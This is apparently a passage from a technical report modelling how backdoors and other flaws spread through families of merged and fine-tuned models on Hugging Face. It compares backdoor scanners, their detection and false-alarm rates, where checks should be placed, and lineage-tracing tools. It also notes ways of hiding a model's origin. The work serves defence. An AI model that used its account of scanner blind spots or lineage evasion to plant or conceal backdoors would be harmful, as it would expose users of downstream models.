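Crossing the threshold would matter most for flaws that are already common. Suppose s = 0.9 in a family like Mistral's, where 18.5% of new models are two-parent merges, and developers choose parents at random. The flaw would eventually settle at about 44% of models, but while it was rare, the family would have to grow about 36,000-fold for the flaw's share to double. Merges would have a visible effect much sooner on a flaw in the root model. Once the family reached 11,187 models, the size of the Mistral cluster, about 63% would be flawed, compared with 39% if every model had only one parent.

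### When most parents must be flawed

Under the majority rule, a new model with three parents is flawed only if at least two of them pass on the flaw. The probability is

f(x) = 3(sx)² − 2(sx)³.

Under the majority rule, when the flawed share x is small, the next model's chance of being flawed is far smaller than x, so a rare flaw loses share. If one model in 1,000 is flawed and s = 1, the next model has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being flawed if one flawed parent is enough, but only about 3 in 1,000,000 under the majority rule. The probability that the flaw ever spreads to a second model under the majority rule is about 0.3%. Adding more parents doesn't help the flaw spread, because a single flawed model is even less likely to supply most of them.

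A common flaw can still persist if s is above 8/9. At s = 0.9, a flaw that starts in more than 74% of models settles at 93% of them, while a rarer one dies out. The majority rule could therefore preserve a flaw that began in a family's root while eliminating those that appeared later.

Antunović and colleagues show that when there is no loss, majority choice leads to one type's share tending to 100%.

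They also analyse a rule that fits chat templates better. If a merged model copies the template of one randomly chosen parent, and k of its m parents have the tampered template, it copies that template with probability p_k = k/m. On average, merging then neither raises nor lowers the tampered template's share, and chance in the early stages largely determines where the share settles. Antunović and colleagues' proof implies that once the network has added 10,000 nodes, the share typically drifts by no more than about one percentage point. However, if even a small fraction of developers replace the template with a clean one, the tampered template's share declines towards zero.

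### Noisy majority copying

Mathematicians have studied a related problem on directed acyclic graphs, which are directed graphs without cycles. A derivation graph is acyclic because no model can be its own ancestor.

In *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018) arrange nodes in layers below a single source, which holds a 0 or a 1. Each later node receives values from several randomly chosen nodes in the previous layer. Each link independently flips the value it carries with probability δ, and the node adopts the majority value. They ask whether someone who sees only a very deep layer can guess the source's value better than a coin toss.

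*Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018) proves that with three parents, the critical flip probability is 1/6. Below this threshold, a layer with mostly 1s tends to produce another layer with mostly 1s, so the source's value can survive indefinitely. Above it, the layers drift towards an even split. The layers must also be large enough that chance doesn't wipe out the majority, but their size only needs to grow with the logarithm of the depth. In a tree, layer size must grow exponentially with depth, because nodes with one parent cannot correct errors by voting.

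Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2025), in *Broadcasting in random recursive DAGs*, study a graph that is closer to a model-sharing site. Nodes arrive one at a time and can have any earlier nodes as parents. With three parents, they find three possible outcomes:

- If the flip probability is below 1/6, the population settles with one value in a lasting majority, more often the value that was in the majority at the start. At a flip probability of 10%, the split is about 94% to 6%.
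- Between 1/6 and 1/3, the split tends to 50–50, but the slight majority that remains is still some evidence of the starting values.
- At 1/3 or above, the final majority is no better than a coin toss as a guide to the starting values.

These thresholds do not apply directly to backdoors, because they assume that a flip is as likely to make a clean value flawed as to make a flawed value clean. At a flip probability of 10%, a model with three clean parents would have a 2.8% chance of becoming flawed, and heavy noise would leave half of all models flawed. Fine-tuning, by contrast, often removes a backdoor but almost never creates a particular attacker's backdoor by accident.

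If links can only lose a flaw, heavy noise eliminates it. With three parents and majority copying, a common flaw then survives only if links lose it less than 1/9 of the time (11%), compared with 1/6 (17%) when flips are symmetric. Symmetric flips are more plausible for weaknesses that fine-tuning can either create or remove, such as susceptibility to prompt injection. The two rates may still differ, because full fine-tuning raises that susceptibility more often than it lowers it.

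### Threshold cascades

The dilution rule, under which a flaw survives a merge only if the flawed parents' combined coefficient is high enough, falls between the other two. It resembles the threshold cascades that Watts studied, in which a node changes once a fraction φ of its neighbours have changed. Cachero (2026) points out in *Compounding Vulnerability* that a single neighbour can therefore change a node only if the node has at most 1/φ neighbours.

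For a merge with equal coefficients, the relevant neighbours are its parents. If a flaw persists only when the flawed parents' coefficients add up to at least 0.3, one flawed parent is enough in a merge of two or three models, but not in a merge of four or more. If the threshold is 0.1, one flawed parent is enough in a merge of up to ten models.

Merging many models at once can stop a flaw that is easily diluted, but it can speed up the spread of one that resists dilution. A rare flaw seldom reaches the same merge through two parents, so merges with too many parents for a single flawed one to pass it on contribute almost nothing to its spread, and the threshold condition must exclude them. Suppose half of new models have two parents, half have five, and s = 0.9. If one flawed parent is always enough, s times the mean number of parents is 3.15, and the flaw spreads. If flawed parents need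 a combined coefficient of at least 0.3 to pass on the flaw, only the two-parent merges count. They contribute an average of one parent per new model, so the product falls to 0.9 and the flaw dies out.

Cachero's simulations show how much such barriers can matter. In networks of 2,000 nodes with φ = 0.22, changing one node affected an average of 0.28% of the network. Allowing a single neighbour to change any of the hubs (the 10% of nodes with the most links) raised this to 96.5%. However, links in those networks work in both directions, so all of a hub's neighbours help keep it unchanged. A hub on Hugging Face has many children but few or no parents, and its children do not help keep it unchanged. The equivalent barriers there are merges with many parents, such as the 65-parent merge in Chen and colleagues' census.

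### One component does not mean one shared flaw

Merging might join nearly all models into one component. Laufer and colleagues call this a phase transition, but they do not estimate when it might happen.

Such a component would be little evidence of how far a flaw can spread. Suppose two roots have 10,000 direct children each, and someone merges a child of one root with a child of the other. The merge joins both families, turning two components of 10,001 models into one of 20,003. But a flaw in either root can reach only one additional model, the merge itself, plus any models later derived from it.

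The same gap appears in Rahman and colleagues' data, where the base model with the most descendants has only 3% as many descendants as the largest component has nodes. Their listings were probably incomplete, but even in Chen and colleagues' census, the largest cluster contains only 6% of connected models.

Directed reach can become very large if nearly every model is a merge, but only for flaws in early models. *Ancestries in random d-DAGs* (Burghart, 2026) studies graphs in which every new node has d randomly chosen parents. The table uses its formulas to compare a flaw's average reach among a million models with two parents each to that in a random tree, assuming that every child inherits the flaw (s = 1).

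| Where the flaw begins | Two parents each | One parent each |
|---|---|---|
| 100th model | 960,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000th model | 400,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000th model | 9,800 | 100 |
| 100,000th model | 100 | 10 |
| 500,000th model | 4 | 2 |

Roughly the first thousand models can each reach a sizeable share of the population. This group shrinks quickly as s falls, to about 460 models at s = 0.9 and ten at s = 0.6. Yet all million models belong to a single component at every value of s.

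*The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph* (2023) counts how many earlier nodes the newest node leads back to in the same kind of graph. By Burghart's formula, the newest of a million two-parent models descends from about 2,090 others on average, compared with about 14 in a random tree. This is still only 0.2% of the population, and a flaw that began in any of the other 99.8% could not reach the newest model through recorded derivations. Burghart also finds that two consecutive new models share about 54% of their ancestors, so an early flaw could often reach both.

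Hugging Face is far from this extreme. About a third of models in the two-parent graph have no children, compared with more than 95% of derived models on the site. There is also little sign that merging is becoming the main way to derive models, since its share of derived models was no higher in the February 2026 count than in June 2025.

Even the single component is unlikely to include nearly all models soon, because most new models have no recorded relatives. Developers also cannot use standard merging to join an image generator's family to a language model's, because the models' weights have different shapes.

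## Where should checks be placed to stop a flaw from spreading?

A check prevents the most inherited flaws when it is done on a model that many others will build on, before they are built. Mathematicians have proved that routine checks can also eliminate an error completely if they are frequent and deep enough, but current backdoor scanners may be too unreliable for that result to apply. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

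### A growing body of work with errors and checks

The cumulative knowledge process is a mathematical model of how errors spread through scientific papers or software libraries. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, introduced it for trees grown by preferential attachment. Units of work arrive one at a time, and each builds on one existing unit. Three numbers control the process:

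- ε is the probability that a new unit introduces an error of its own.
- p is the probability that a new unit comes with a check of its ancestors.
- k is the depth of the check, in steps up the tree.

A unit is false if it or any of its ancestors introduced an error, but only a check can reveal this. The check moves up from the new unit and stops at the first unit that introduced an error or that an earlier check exposed. Every unit on the path from the new unit to that one is then exposed as false and can gain no more children. Descendants off that path are also false, but they remain unexposed and can still gain children.

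The table follows a small example with checks of depth two.

| Unit | Builds on | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (root) | none | True |
| 2 | 1 | none | Introduces an error |
| 3 | 2 | none | False, because 2 is |
| 4 | 3 | none | False |
| 5 | 4 | 4, then 3 | Finds nothing, because the error is three steps up |
| 6 | 3 | 3, then 2 | Exposes 2, 3 and 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4, then 3 | Reaches 3, already exposed, so exposes 4 and 7 |

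Unit 5 is now the only false unit that has not been exposed. If the next unit builds on unit 5 and includes a check, the check will reach unit 4 and expose both unit 5 and the new unit. Each successful check removes the top of a false branch, which brings the rest of the branch closer to a known error. But if unit 5 first gains many unchecked descendants, the error may spread faster than checks can expose it.

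### How often and how deep

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first considered a single error in the root, with no new errors afterwards. They proved three results:

- If p is at least 6/7 (about 86%) and k is at least 5, checks eventually expose every unit.
- If p is at most 1/4, the error has a positive probability of surviving forever, however deep the checks go.
- If k is 2, the error can survive forever at any p below 1.

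The outcome is unknown for values of p between 1/4 and 6/7, and for depths of three and four.

Checking more deeply cannot make up for checking rarely, because each check follows a single path. The proof is based on the total number of unexposed branches and their tips. An unchecked unit adds a tip more than half of the time, while a check removes at most one branch and one tip. If p is the probability of a check, the total rises on average by more than 1/2 − 2p with each new unit, so it keeps growing if p is 1/4 or less.

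Deeper checks limit the damage. If p is at least 12/(2k−3), where k is the depth of the checks, no connected group of unexposed false units is likely to grow faster than about n^0.55, where n is the total number of units. At p = 1/4, meeting this condition requires checks at least 26 steps deep.

Frequent, deep checks eventually eliminate each error even when new ones keep appearing. At any moment, the expected number of unexposed false units is at most ε(1−p)/(1−ε) times the number of true ones. With ε = 10%, p = 90% and k = 5, this limit is about one unexposed false unit for every 90 true ones.

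*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to units with several parents, other ways of choosing parents, and a small share of units placed by an adversary. Errors can still be eliminated in all of these cases.

They also proved that if each new unit makes at most one check, errors can survive forever whenever p is below ε. Among the descendants of an error, a new unit introduces another error and goes unchecked with probability ε(1−p). With probability p(1−ε), a new unit is sound and makes a check, which removes at most one source of error. The first probability minus the second is ε − p, so sources of error accumulate when ε is larger than p.

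If each unit is checked with probability p and a check recognises an error with probability d, the elimination results still hold with p × d in place of p. Checking every unit with a method that recognises 90% of errors is therefore as good as checking 90% of units perfectly.

A strong preference for popular parents makes elimination harder to guarantee. The version that best matched Hugging Face gave a model with c children a weight of 1 + 20c. Putting that weight into Brandenberger and colleagues' theorem raises the sufficient value of p from 86% to 97%, because each unchecked child makes its false parent much more likely to be reused. These values may not be necessary, so a lower rate of checking might also work.

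### Where models differ from papers and code

A fine-tuned model can lose its parent's backdoor, but the theory treats everything built on an error as false. Marking every model on a path as flawed would therefore mislabel some clean ones. The theory's requirements are probably too strict for flaws that often disappear without any check.

The requirement that p exceed ε matters mainly for accidental weaknesses. Malicious models appear to be rare, judging by the scan Düzgün described, so even occasional checks would put p above ε. But full fine-tuning made prompt injection noticeably more successful in the typical pair Chen and colleagues tested. If that counts as introducing a flaw, ε is above one half for fully fine-tuned models.

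Exposure is also weaker in practice because people can still download a flagged model, build on it or upload a copy under another name. Some of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied have models derived from them, though these may predate the flags.

A model that inherits a backdoor contains it, so a scanner can examine that model without tracing its ancestors. In this respect, models are easier to check than papers, because a false paper can reason flawlessly from a false premise, and its reader then has to find the earlier paper that introduced the error. However, some scanners look only at the difference between a model and its parent, so they miss anything the parent already had. A developer who relies on them has to check every link back to a trusted model.

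### How reliably scanners find backdoors

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that checks one model at a time for backdoors without needing to know the trigger. It relies on a finding in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, which can make the model reproduce those examples. The scanner then looks for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it may also activate the backdoor.

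*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their trusted parent. A script lists the words that the weight changes affect most, without running either model on any text. A language model reads the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, then judges whether anything else has changed. The main backdoor in the tests made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address.

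The table includes two other methods of searching the model files for traces of a backdoor. The Microsoft figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, and the last row comes from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, backdoors with a fixed response | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
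| Bulut, full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Khilar, adjusted for the size of the weight changes | all | 0 of 6 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |

Most of the tests included too few clean models to establish a low false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is consistent with a true rate as high as 21%. The scanner in the last row labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", along with the one backdoored model it missed, so it never declared a model clean. Khilar initially got false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. An adjustment removed these false alarms, but public models vary in many ways besides learning rate.

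Detection also depends on the type of model and backdoor. Bulut's method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, and adapters are the most common kind of derived model on Hugging Face. When the language model was instead given a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes. When it was given only the weight changes, it failed in all 12 attempts to find a backdoor that altered a single character of the address.

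Triggers based on meaning, such as a topic or a date, are harder to recover than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The test used plain sampling, which is only the first step of Microsoft's procedure, so it shows only that this step can yield very little. Qin, Hua and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that they could recover triggers of this kind in toy models but not in more realistic ones, even though they knew what the planted behaviour was.

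Other detectors work while someone is using the model. In *LoRAScan* (2026), a detector for adapters rejected 98.5% of inputs containing a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. Such a detector protects the user, but other developers can still build on the backdoored adapter.

With a detection rate of 88%, developers would have to check 98% of new models to reach the theory's 6/7. With Bulut's rate of 85%, even checking every model would fall slightly short. The calculation assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, but a scanner that misses a backdoor once will probably miss it again in the same model, and perhaps in that model's children.

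### Hubs or every new model?

The table compares ways of using a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors. It assumes a family of a million models with uniform choice of parents and s = 0.9. Each scan happens when the model is published, and nobody builds on a flagged model or investigates its relatives. Each entry is the expected number of unflagged models with the flaw. In the "independent" column, each scan has a separate 88% chance of detecting the backdoor. In the "repeated" columns, the scanner either always detects a particular backdoor or never does.

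| Models scanned | Flaw in the root, independent misses | Flaw in the root, repeated misses | Flaw in a random model, repeated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 261,000 | 261,000 | 7.6 |
| Root only | 32,000 | 32,000 | 7.4 |
| A random tenth | 82,000 | 93,000 | 4.8 |
| All | 0.6 | 32,000 | 0.9 |

If a flaw is in the root model, scanning the root once is more effective than scanning 100,000 randomly chosen models. If a scanner that misses the flaw in the root also misses it in every other model, using it on the other 999,999 models adds nothing, so a second scanner of a different design would be more useful. Scanning every model helps most with flaws that begin outside the root, but these usually reach few models.

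The largest Hugging Face clusters are nearly perfect stars, in which almost every model derives directly from one root. This strengthens the case for placing checks at hubs. In a star, scanning the root reduces the expected number of flawed children by 88%, the same reduction as scanning every child. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, that means one scan instead of about 32,500.

The ten largest roots are upstream of about 31% of connected models. Scanning them would cover flaws that begin in those roots, but not flaws that developers add further down. Flaws added downstream may be more common, since very few flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' data had a flagged parent. The roots also come mostly from large companies, and attackers may find their models harder to tamper with than a popular derivative.

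A compromise is to scan a model when another model is first derived from it. The figures in the table come from applying Bulut's false-alarm rate of 2.2% to Chen and colleagues' census.

| Models scanned | Number of scans | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest roots | 10 | 0.2 |
| Every model with a recorded child | 49,648 | 1,090 |
| Every connected model | 566,022 | 12,400 |
| Every model | 1.82 million | 39,800 |

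The second option covers every recorded parent by scanning under 3% of the site. It leaves out models that people download but don't build on, such as the malicious GGUF files that Düzgün described. Protecting the users of those models requires choosing what to scan by downloads as well as by children.

False alarms would be a bigger obstacle to scanning every model than computing time. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, Bulut's rates would give about 260 false alarms for every real detection. The scans in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* took 7 to 146 seconds. Even at 146 seconds per scan, seven machines could keep up with the 27,311 models that developers added each week in early 2025, although very large models would presumably take longer.

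The timing of a check matters as much as the choice of model. If someone had exposed a flaw in FLUX.1-dev in mid-March 2025, when its cluster had 22,725 models, the warning would have come before another 10,000 joined over the next 16 weeks. The same warning about Qwen1.5-0.5B would have come before only 25 more models joined its cluster.

Hubs also get more scrutiny if developers check the models they build on. Suppose 5% of the developers who build on a hub scan it, and each scan has an independent 88% chance of finding its backdoor. On average, they would find the backdoor by the time the hub had 23 children, with a 99% chance of finding it by the hundredth. That chance falls to 87% if every scan misses a backdoor that one scan misses. A flawed model with one or two children would probably escape such occasional checks, which is how errors persist in the theory when checks are rare (low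 p).

### What happens when hubs are removed

Network researchers often study a stronger intervention, deleting the nodes with the most links. Cachero removed the most-linked 10% of nodes from networks of 2,000 nodes grown by preferential attachment, in which each new node linked to two existing ones. This raised the percolation threshold, the share of links that must stay live for a large part of the network to remain connected, from 0.174 to 0.776. Such a change makes a power grid less resilient, but it would also hinder a flaw, because one with s = 0.5 could spread widely before the removal but not after it.

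Removing the hubs made some threshold cascades larger. At a threshold of 0.22, the average cascade grew from 0.86% of the network to 23.1%, because the hubs had been blocking the spread. At a threshold of 0.10, the hubs blocked little of the spread, and removing them shrank the average cascade from 90% to 43%.

Removing the top 10% of nodes made cascades worse in all ten networks where each new node made two links, but in only two of the ten where each new node made one. Hugging Face is much closer to the one-link case, since its derived models have barely more than one parent on average.

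All of these networks are undirected, so they exaggerate how much removing a hub would help on Hugging Face. In a star with one hub, 999 other models and s = 0.5, a flaw that began in an outer model and could travel both ways would reach the hub half of the time and, from there, an average of half of the other models, for an expected reach of 251. In a derivation graph, flaws pass only from parent to child, so the same flaw would stay in the model where it began, and removing the hub would prevent nothing. Removal helps only with flaws in the hub or its ancestors, and it protects only children that have not yet been made, because existing children keep their own copies of the weights.

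A model with fewer children can be better to check than the one with the most. In the granite-3.1 family, only two of the root's children have descendants. Checking those two could stop a flaw from reaching 128 later models, whether it began in the root or in one of the two.

Removing a clean model could still help a flaw spread through a merge. Under the dilution rule with a threshold of 0.3, one flawed parent passes on its flaw in an equal merge of three models, where its share is 1/3, but not in an equal merge of four, where its share is 1/4. If a developer planned to merge one flawed model with three clean ones, and the site removed a clean one, perhaps because of a false alarm, the flaw would survive in a merge of the remaining three.

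## Can the descendants of a flawed model be found and repaired?

Published records identify only some of a flawed model's descendants, though comparing weights can reveal many of the others. Repairing them is harder, because someone has to fix each flawed descendant separately. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

### How complete are the records?

Chen and colleagues checked the lineage records of 378 popular text-generation models against developers' websites, code repositories and other documentation. Of the 177 models that declared a parent, 172 (97%) declared it correctly. Another 79 had a parent but declared none, so the records were correct for 172 of 251 derived models, or 68.5%.

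*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. Horwitz and colleagues had found a similar share in 2024 among more than 800,000 models. About 36% had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, and about a third of the remaining cards contained nothing useful about the model's origin.

The two figures differ mainly because the 60% includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare, and the 68.5% leaves them out. When such models are included, 201 of the 378 models in Chen and colleagues' sample (53%) declare no parent, but 122 of those 201 have no parent.

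Popularity probably explains some of the remaining gap. Stalnaker and colleagues cite earlier studies that found incomplete documentation more often in less popular models, so 68.5% is probably too high for the whole site. Even at that rate, Hugging Face would have had about 240,000 derived models without a recorded parent in June 2025.

Some errors come from the site's limited choice of labels. It has no label for a model converted to another file format, and Chen and colleagues found a converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B listed as a fine-tune.

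Other cards name the root of the family instead of the parent. After inspecting 500 cards by hand, Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. A search from the root will still find a model labeled this way, but a search from a flawed model between the two will miss it. If developers fill in the metadata field the same way, some families are less star-shaped than they appear.

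### Tracing descendants is also percolation

Someone who follows recorded links down from a flawed model can reach a descendant only if every link on at least one path to it is recorded. This is the percolation problem again, but with the chance that a link is recorded replacing the chance that a flaw survives it. The table assumes that there is only one path and that each link's chance of being recorded is independent of the others.

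| Steps from the flawed model | Traceable if 68.5% of links have records | If 90% do | If 95% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 47% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 32% | 73% | 86% |
| 6 | 10% | 53% | 74% |

Missing records therefore matter most in deep families. A search finds about two-thirds of the children in a star, however many there are, but only a tenth of the models six steps down in a deep family. One missing link near the top, such as the one between gemma-2b and gemma-2b-it, can hide a whole branch. In the seven-model example with s = 0.8, a flaw in A reaches 4.4 descendants on average, and a search of the records finds 2.7 of them.

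The links are unlikely to be independent. A developer who produces a series of models with one script will probably record every parent or none. If each line of descent were recorded either completely or not at all, 68.5% of six-step lines would be traceable instead of 10%. Merges may be easier to trace than other models, because popular merging tools usually list all the parents in the model card.

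### Recovering lineage from weights

Two models trained independently have quite different weights, even if they have the same design, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. MoTHer, a method for reconstructing model family trees (Horwitz et al., 2024), therefore starts by grouping models into families by the distance between their weights.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. To infer the order, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights are far from the average. Kurtosis tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so the model with the lower value in a pair is probably the fine-tuned one. The software then searches for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that runs against the direction kurtosis suggests.

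MoTHer recovered 94% of the links among 105 fully fine-tuned image-recognition models, and 83% in a mixture of full fine-tunes and adapters. The researchers had trained all these models themselves. When *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* tested the method on three families from Hugging Face, it recovered only 19% to 51% of the links.

A new method in the same paper recovered 79% to 85% by using facts about how people publish models. In more than 400,000 recorded derivations, the parent had the earlier upload date 99.7% of the time, and 99.4% of quantised models had no children. The method therefore uses upload dates to infer which model is the parent, and never treats a quantised copy as a parent. It also tries to distinguish successive snapshots of one training run, which form a chain, from variants that all derive directly from one parent. For merges, it uses the parents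 named in the model card, if any.

### Tools from 2026

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with samples from 37 base models. In a test on real models whose origin the developers had documented outside the metadata field, the tool chose the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 scored models. It also made no false links in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

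That record is consistent with a false-link rate of up to 2.8% per comparison. Even a 1% rate would be a problem, because each scan makes 37 comparisons. At that rate, if errors were independent, scans would wrongly link about 31% of unrelated models to at least one base.

The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge. It always samples the same positions, so a merged model's sample is roughly the same mixture of its parents' samples as the full model is of its parents:

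y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + βₙ(xₙ − x₀)

Here y is the sample from the merged model, x₀ is from the base, x₁ to xₙ are from the parents, and each β is a merging coefficient. For Monarch-7B, whose developer published coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Such estimates could help predict whether dilution has disabled a flaw. However, the user must supply the candidate parents. In one test that left out the true parent, the tool gave a grandparent a coefficient of 0.44, though it correctly did not classify the model as a merge.

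Ritch designed Spanner to compare language models of different sizes and with different tokenizers. It detected 82 of 83 known parent-child pairs at a setting that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs from different developers. When the test also included unrelated models from the same developer, it detected 78. Spanner does not show which model is the parent. It can detect merges, since an equal merge was about 0.145 from each parent, while unrelated models are about 1.57 apart.

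Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, and Spanner's results conflicted with two. Even a nearly correct label can mislead. In a separate finding, eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights were almost identical to those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before instruction tuning. If instruction tuning had introduced a flaw, anyone tracing it through the labels would wrongly suspect all eight models.

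Searching a whole site this way looks affordable. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each costs about $30, excluding downloads. Hugging Face had 441,895 text-generation models in November 2026, so processing them all at that rate would cost about $13,000. Finding relatives of one flawed model would then take only one quick comparison per model.

Some methods work without the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later models inherit part of the increase. A child should therefore assign higher probabilities than its parent to examples from one training task, and higher probabilities than its grandparent to examples from two. The probabilities fall from descendant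 to ancestor, which shows which model came first.

Across 25 small trees, the main method identified the correct parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% with similar examples. Guessing that every model derived directly from the root was right 32% of the time. The method requires knowing which tasks developers used for training, and it excludes merges. A reference method that compared weights found every link, though not which model was the parent, so the main method is mainly useful when a model is available only through an online service and its weights can't be compared.

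Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, identify image generators from sets of pictures the generators produced. With 16 pictures per set, their method, LineagePrint, traced 551 of 576 sets from lightly changed models and merges to the correct base model. It did so for only 1 of 360 sets from models that developers had heavily fine-tuned towards a particular style.

False links are harder to judge in this case. In a broader test with eight pictures per set, LineagePrint failed to flag 34% of sets from unregistered generators as unfamiliar, but many of those generators were relatives of registered ones. It mistook registered generators for new ones 2% of the time, or 35% of the time when the researchers calibrated it on pictures that had not gone through the same compression or resizing as the test pictures.

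| Method | What it compares | Correct results | False links | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoTHer, from Horwitz and colleagues | Weights | 19–51% of links in real families | Up to 81% | Not handled in the main method |
| *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* | Weights and upload dates | 79–85% of links in real families | Up to 21% | Uses parents named in the card |
| modelDNA, from Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of weights | 13 of 13 parents | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs | Estimates coefficients for named candidates |
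| Spanner, from Ritch | Weights | 82 of 83 pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs | Detects similarity to each parent |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of text | 74% or 56% of parents | 26% or 44% | Excluded |
| LineagePrint, from Chen, Tan and colleagues | Output images | 551 of 576 sets from light descendants; 1 of 360 from heavy fine-tunes | Unclear | Traced to a base |

The results are not directly comparable because reconstructing a tree requires choosing the exact parent from many close relatives, while Spanner's main test checks only whether two models are related. If a tree method picks the wrong parent, the link counts as false even when that parent belongs to the right family.

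### Missing models and disguised ones

Ogawa and colleagues assume that the collection contains every intermediate model. On a real site, developers keep some models private and delete others. Suppose B was made from A and C from B, but B is missing. Comparing weights may still place C in A's family, so a search for models affected by a flaw that began in A will find C. If the flaw began in B, C will look like an ordinary child of A and may be missed.

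Heavily modified models are also hard to trace. In Ritch's tests, models with extensive further pretraining were typically at a distance of 1.44 from their parents, close to the 1.57 for unrelated models. Missing these descendants may matter less because they are probably less likely to have kept an ordinary backdoor, though one designed to persist could still be present. Weight comparison cannot detect distillation at all.

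Someone can also hide a model's origin deliberately. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that reordering the weights defeats three of modelDNA's four measures. Tan and colleagues used a similar rearrangement to stop jailbreak prompts from transferring, so a legitimate defence could make a child model harder to trace. Spanner is designed to be unaffected by many such changes, but Ritch did not test it against deliberate evasion.

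### Deleting a parent can hide its children

Withdrawing a flawed model stops new downloads from its page but can make existing descendants harder to find. In Chen and colleagues' data, 6,190 models disappeared from Hugging Face in an average week. Of these, 127 had children, and their removal left 528 descendants untraceable.

At least 75 of the 127 also had parents of their own. Deleting a model in the middle of a family makes tracing especially hard. If C was derived from B and B from A, deleting B leaves C's record still listing B, but the record linking B to A is gone. Someone who later discovers a flaw in A cannot follow the links to C.

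*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that 1,612 of the 33,870 parent models it identified had been deleted. Deleting one of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references. The researchers restored its place in the graph by hand, which was possible because the references in its child models still named it.

Deleting a model does not remove its copies either. When Ritch needed the language model MPT-7B, its original page was gone, but another user had published a copy.

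A safer way to withdraw a model would be to remove the weights but leave the page up with its lineage record and a warning. The site could also keep a sample of the weights to find undeclared descendants. Bin Adil and Aamir's samples are only about 1.5 megabytes each. Adapters that load the weights from that page would still stop working.

### Repairing the descendants

A lineage search finds models that may have inherited the flaw. If s is 0.3, about 70% of a flawed model's direct children no longer have it, so it makes sense to test them before repairing them. Each child that still has the flaw must be cleaned, rebuilt from a clean parent or withdrawn.

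Rebuilding is the most direct remedy, but usually only the original developer can do it. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the records listed a dataset for only 11 of the 41 models labelled as fine-tunes. It is also hard to check whether a rebuilt model works as well as the old one, since the records included no performance results for 83% of the sampled models.

Task vectors suggest a shortcut that needs no training data. A developer could add the child's task vector (its difference from the flawed parent) to a clean parent:

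θ_new = θ_clean parent + (θ_child − θ_flawed parent)

The backdoor cancels out if fine-tuning did not change it. The method requires an exact copy of the old weights and a clean parent of the same shape as the flawed one. It may also work badly if the two parents differ greatly, because the fine-tuning changes were fitted to the old weights.

Quantised copies are easier to replace, because their owners can quantise the repaired model without training. An owner who doesn't replace a child model can try to clean it by fine-tuning it further or merging it with clean models. Neither method is reliable, so the owner has to test the result.

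Repairs should start near the top of each affected branch, because a child rebuilt from a parent that is still flawed may inherit the flaw again. Download counts can help decide which branches to repair first. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that for half of the models with children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. Repairing only the parent would leave many users of its descendants exposed.

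### Checksums, signatures and bills of materials

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file almost always changes the code. Checksums would identify exact copies of a flawed model under any name, but not its fine-tuned or quantised children, because their files differ.

Checksums would be more useful if each child's record included its parent's checksum. Over 17 weeks, Chen and colleagues found substantive updates to 13,666 models that had children, more than a quarter of all such models. A record that names only the parent's page does not show whether a child came from the version before or after a flaw appeared. The parent's checksum would identify the version, provided the site kept the checksums of old versions.

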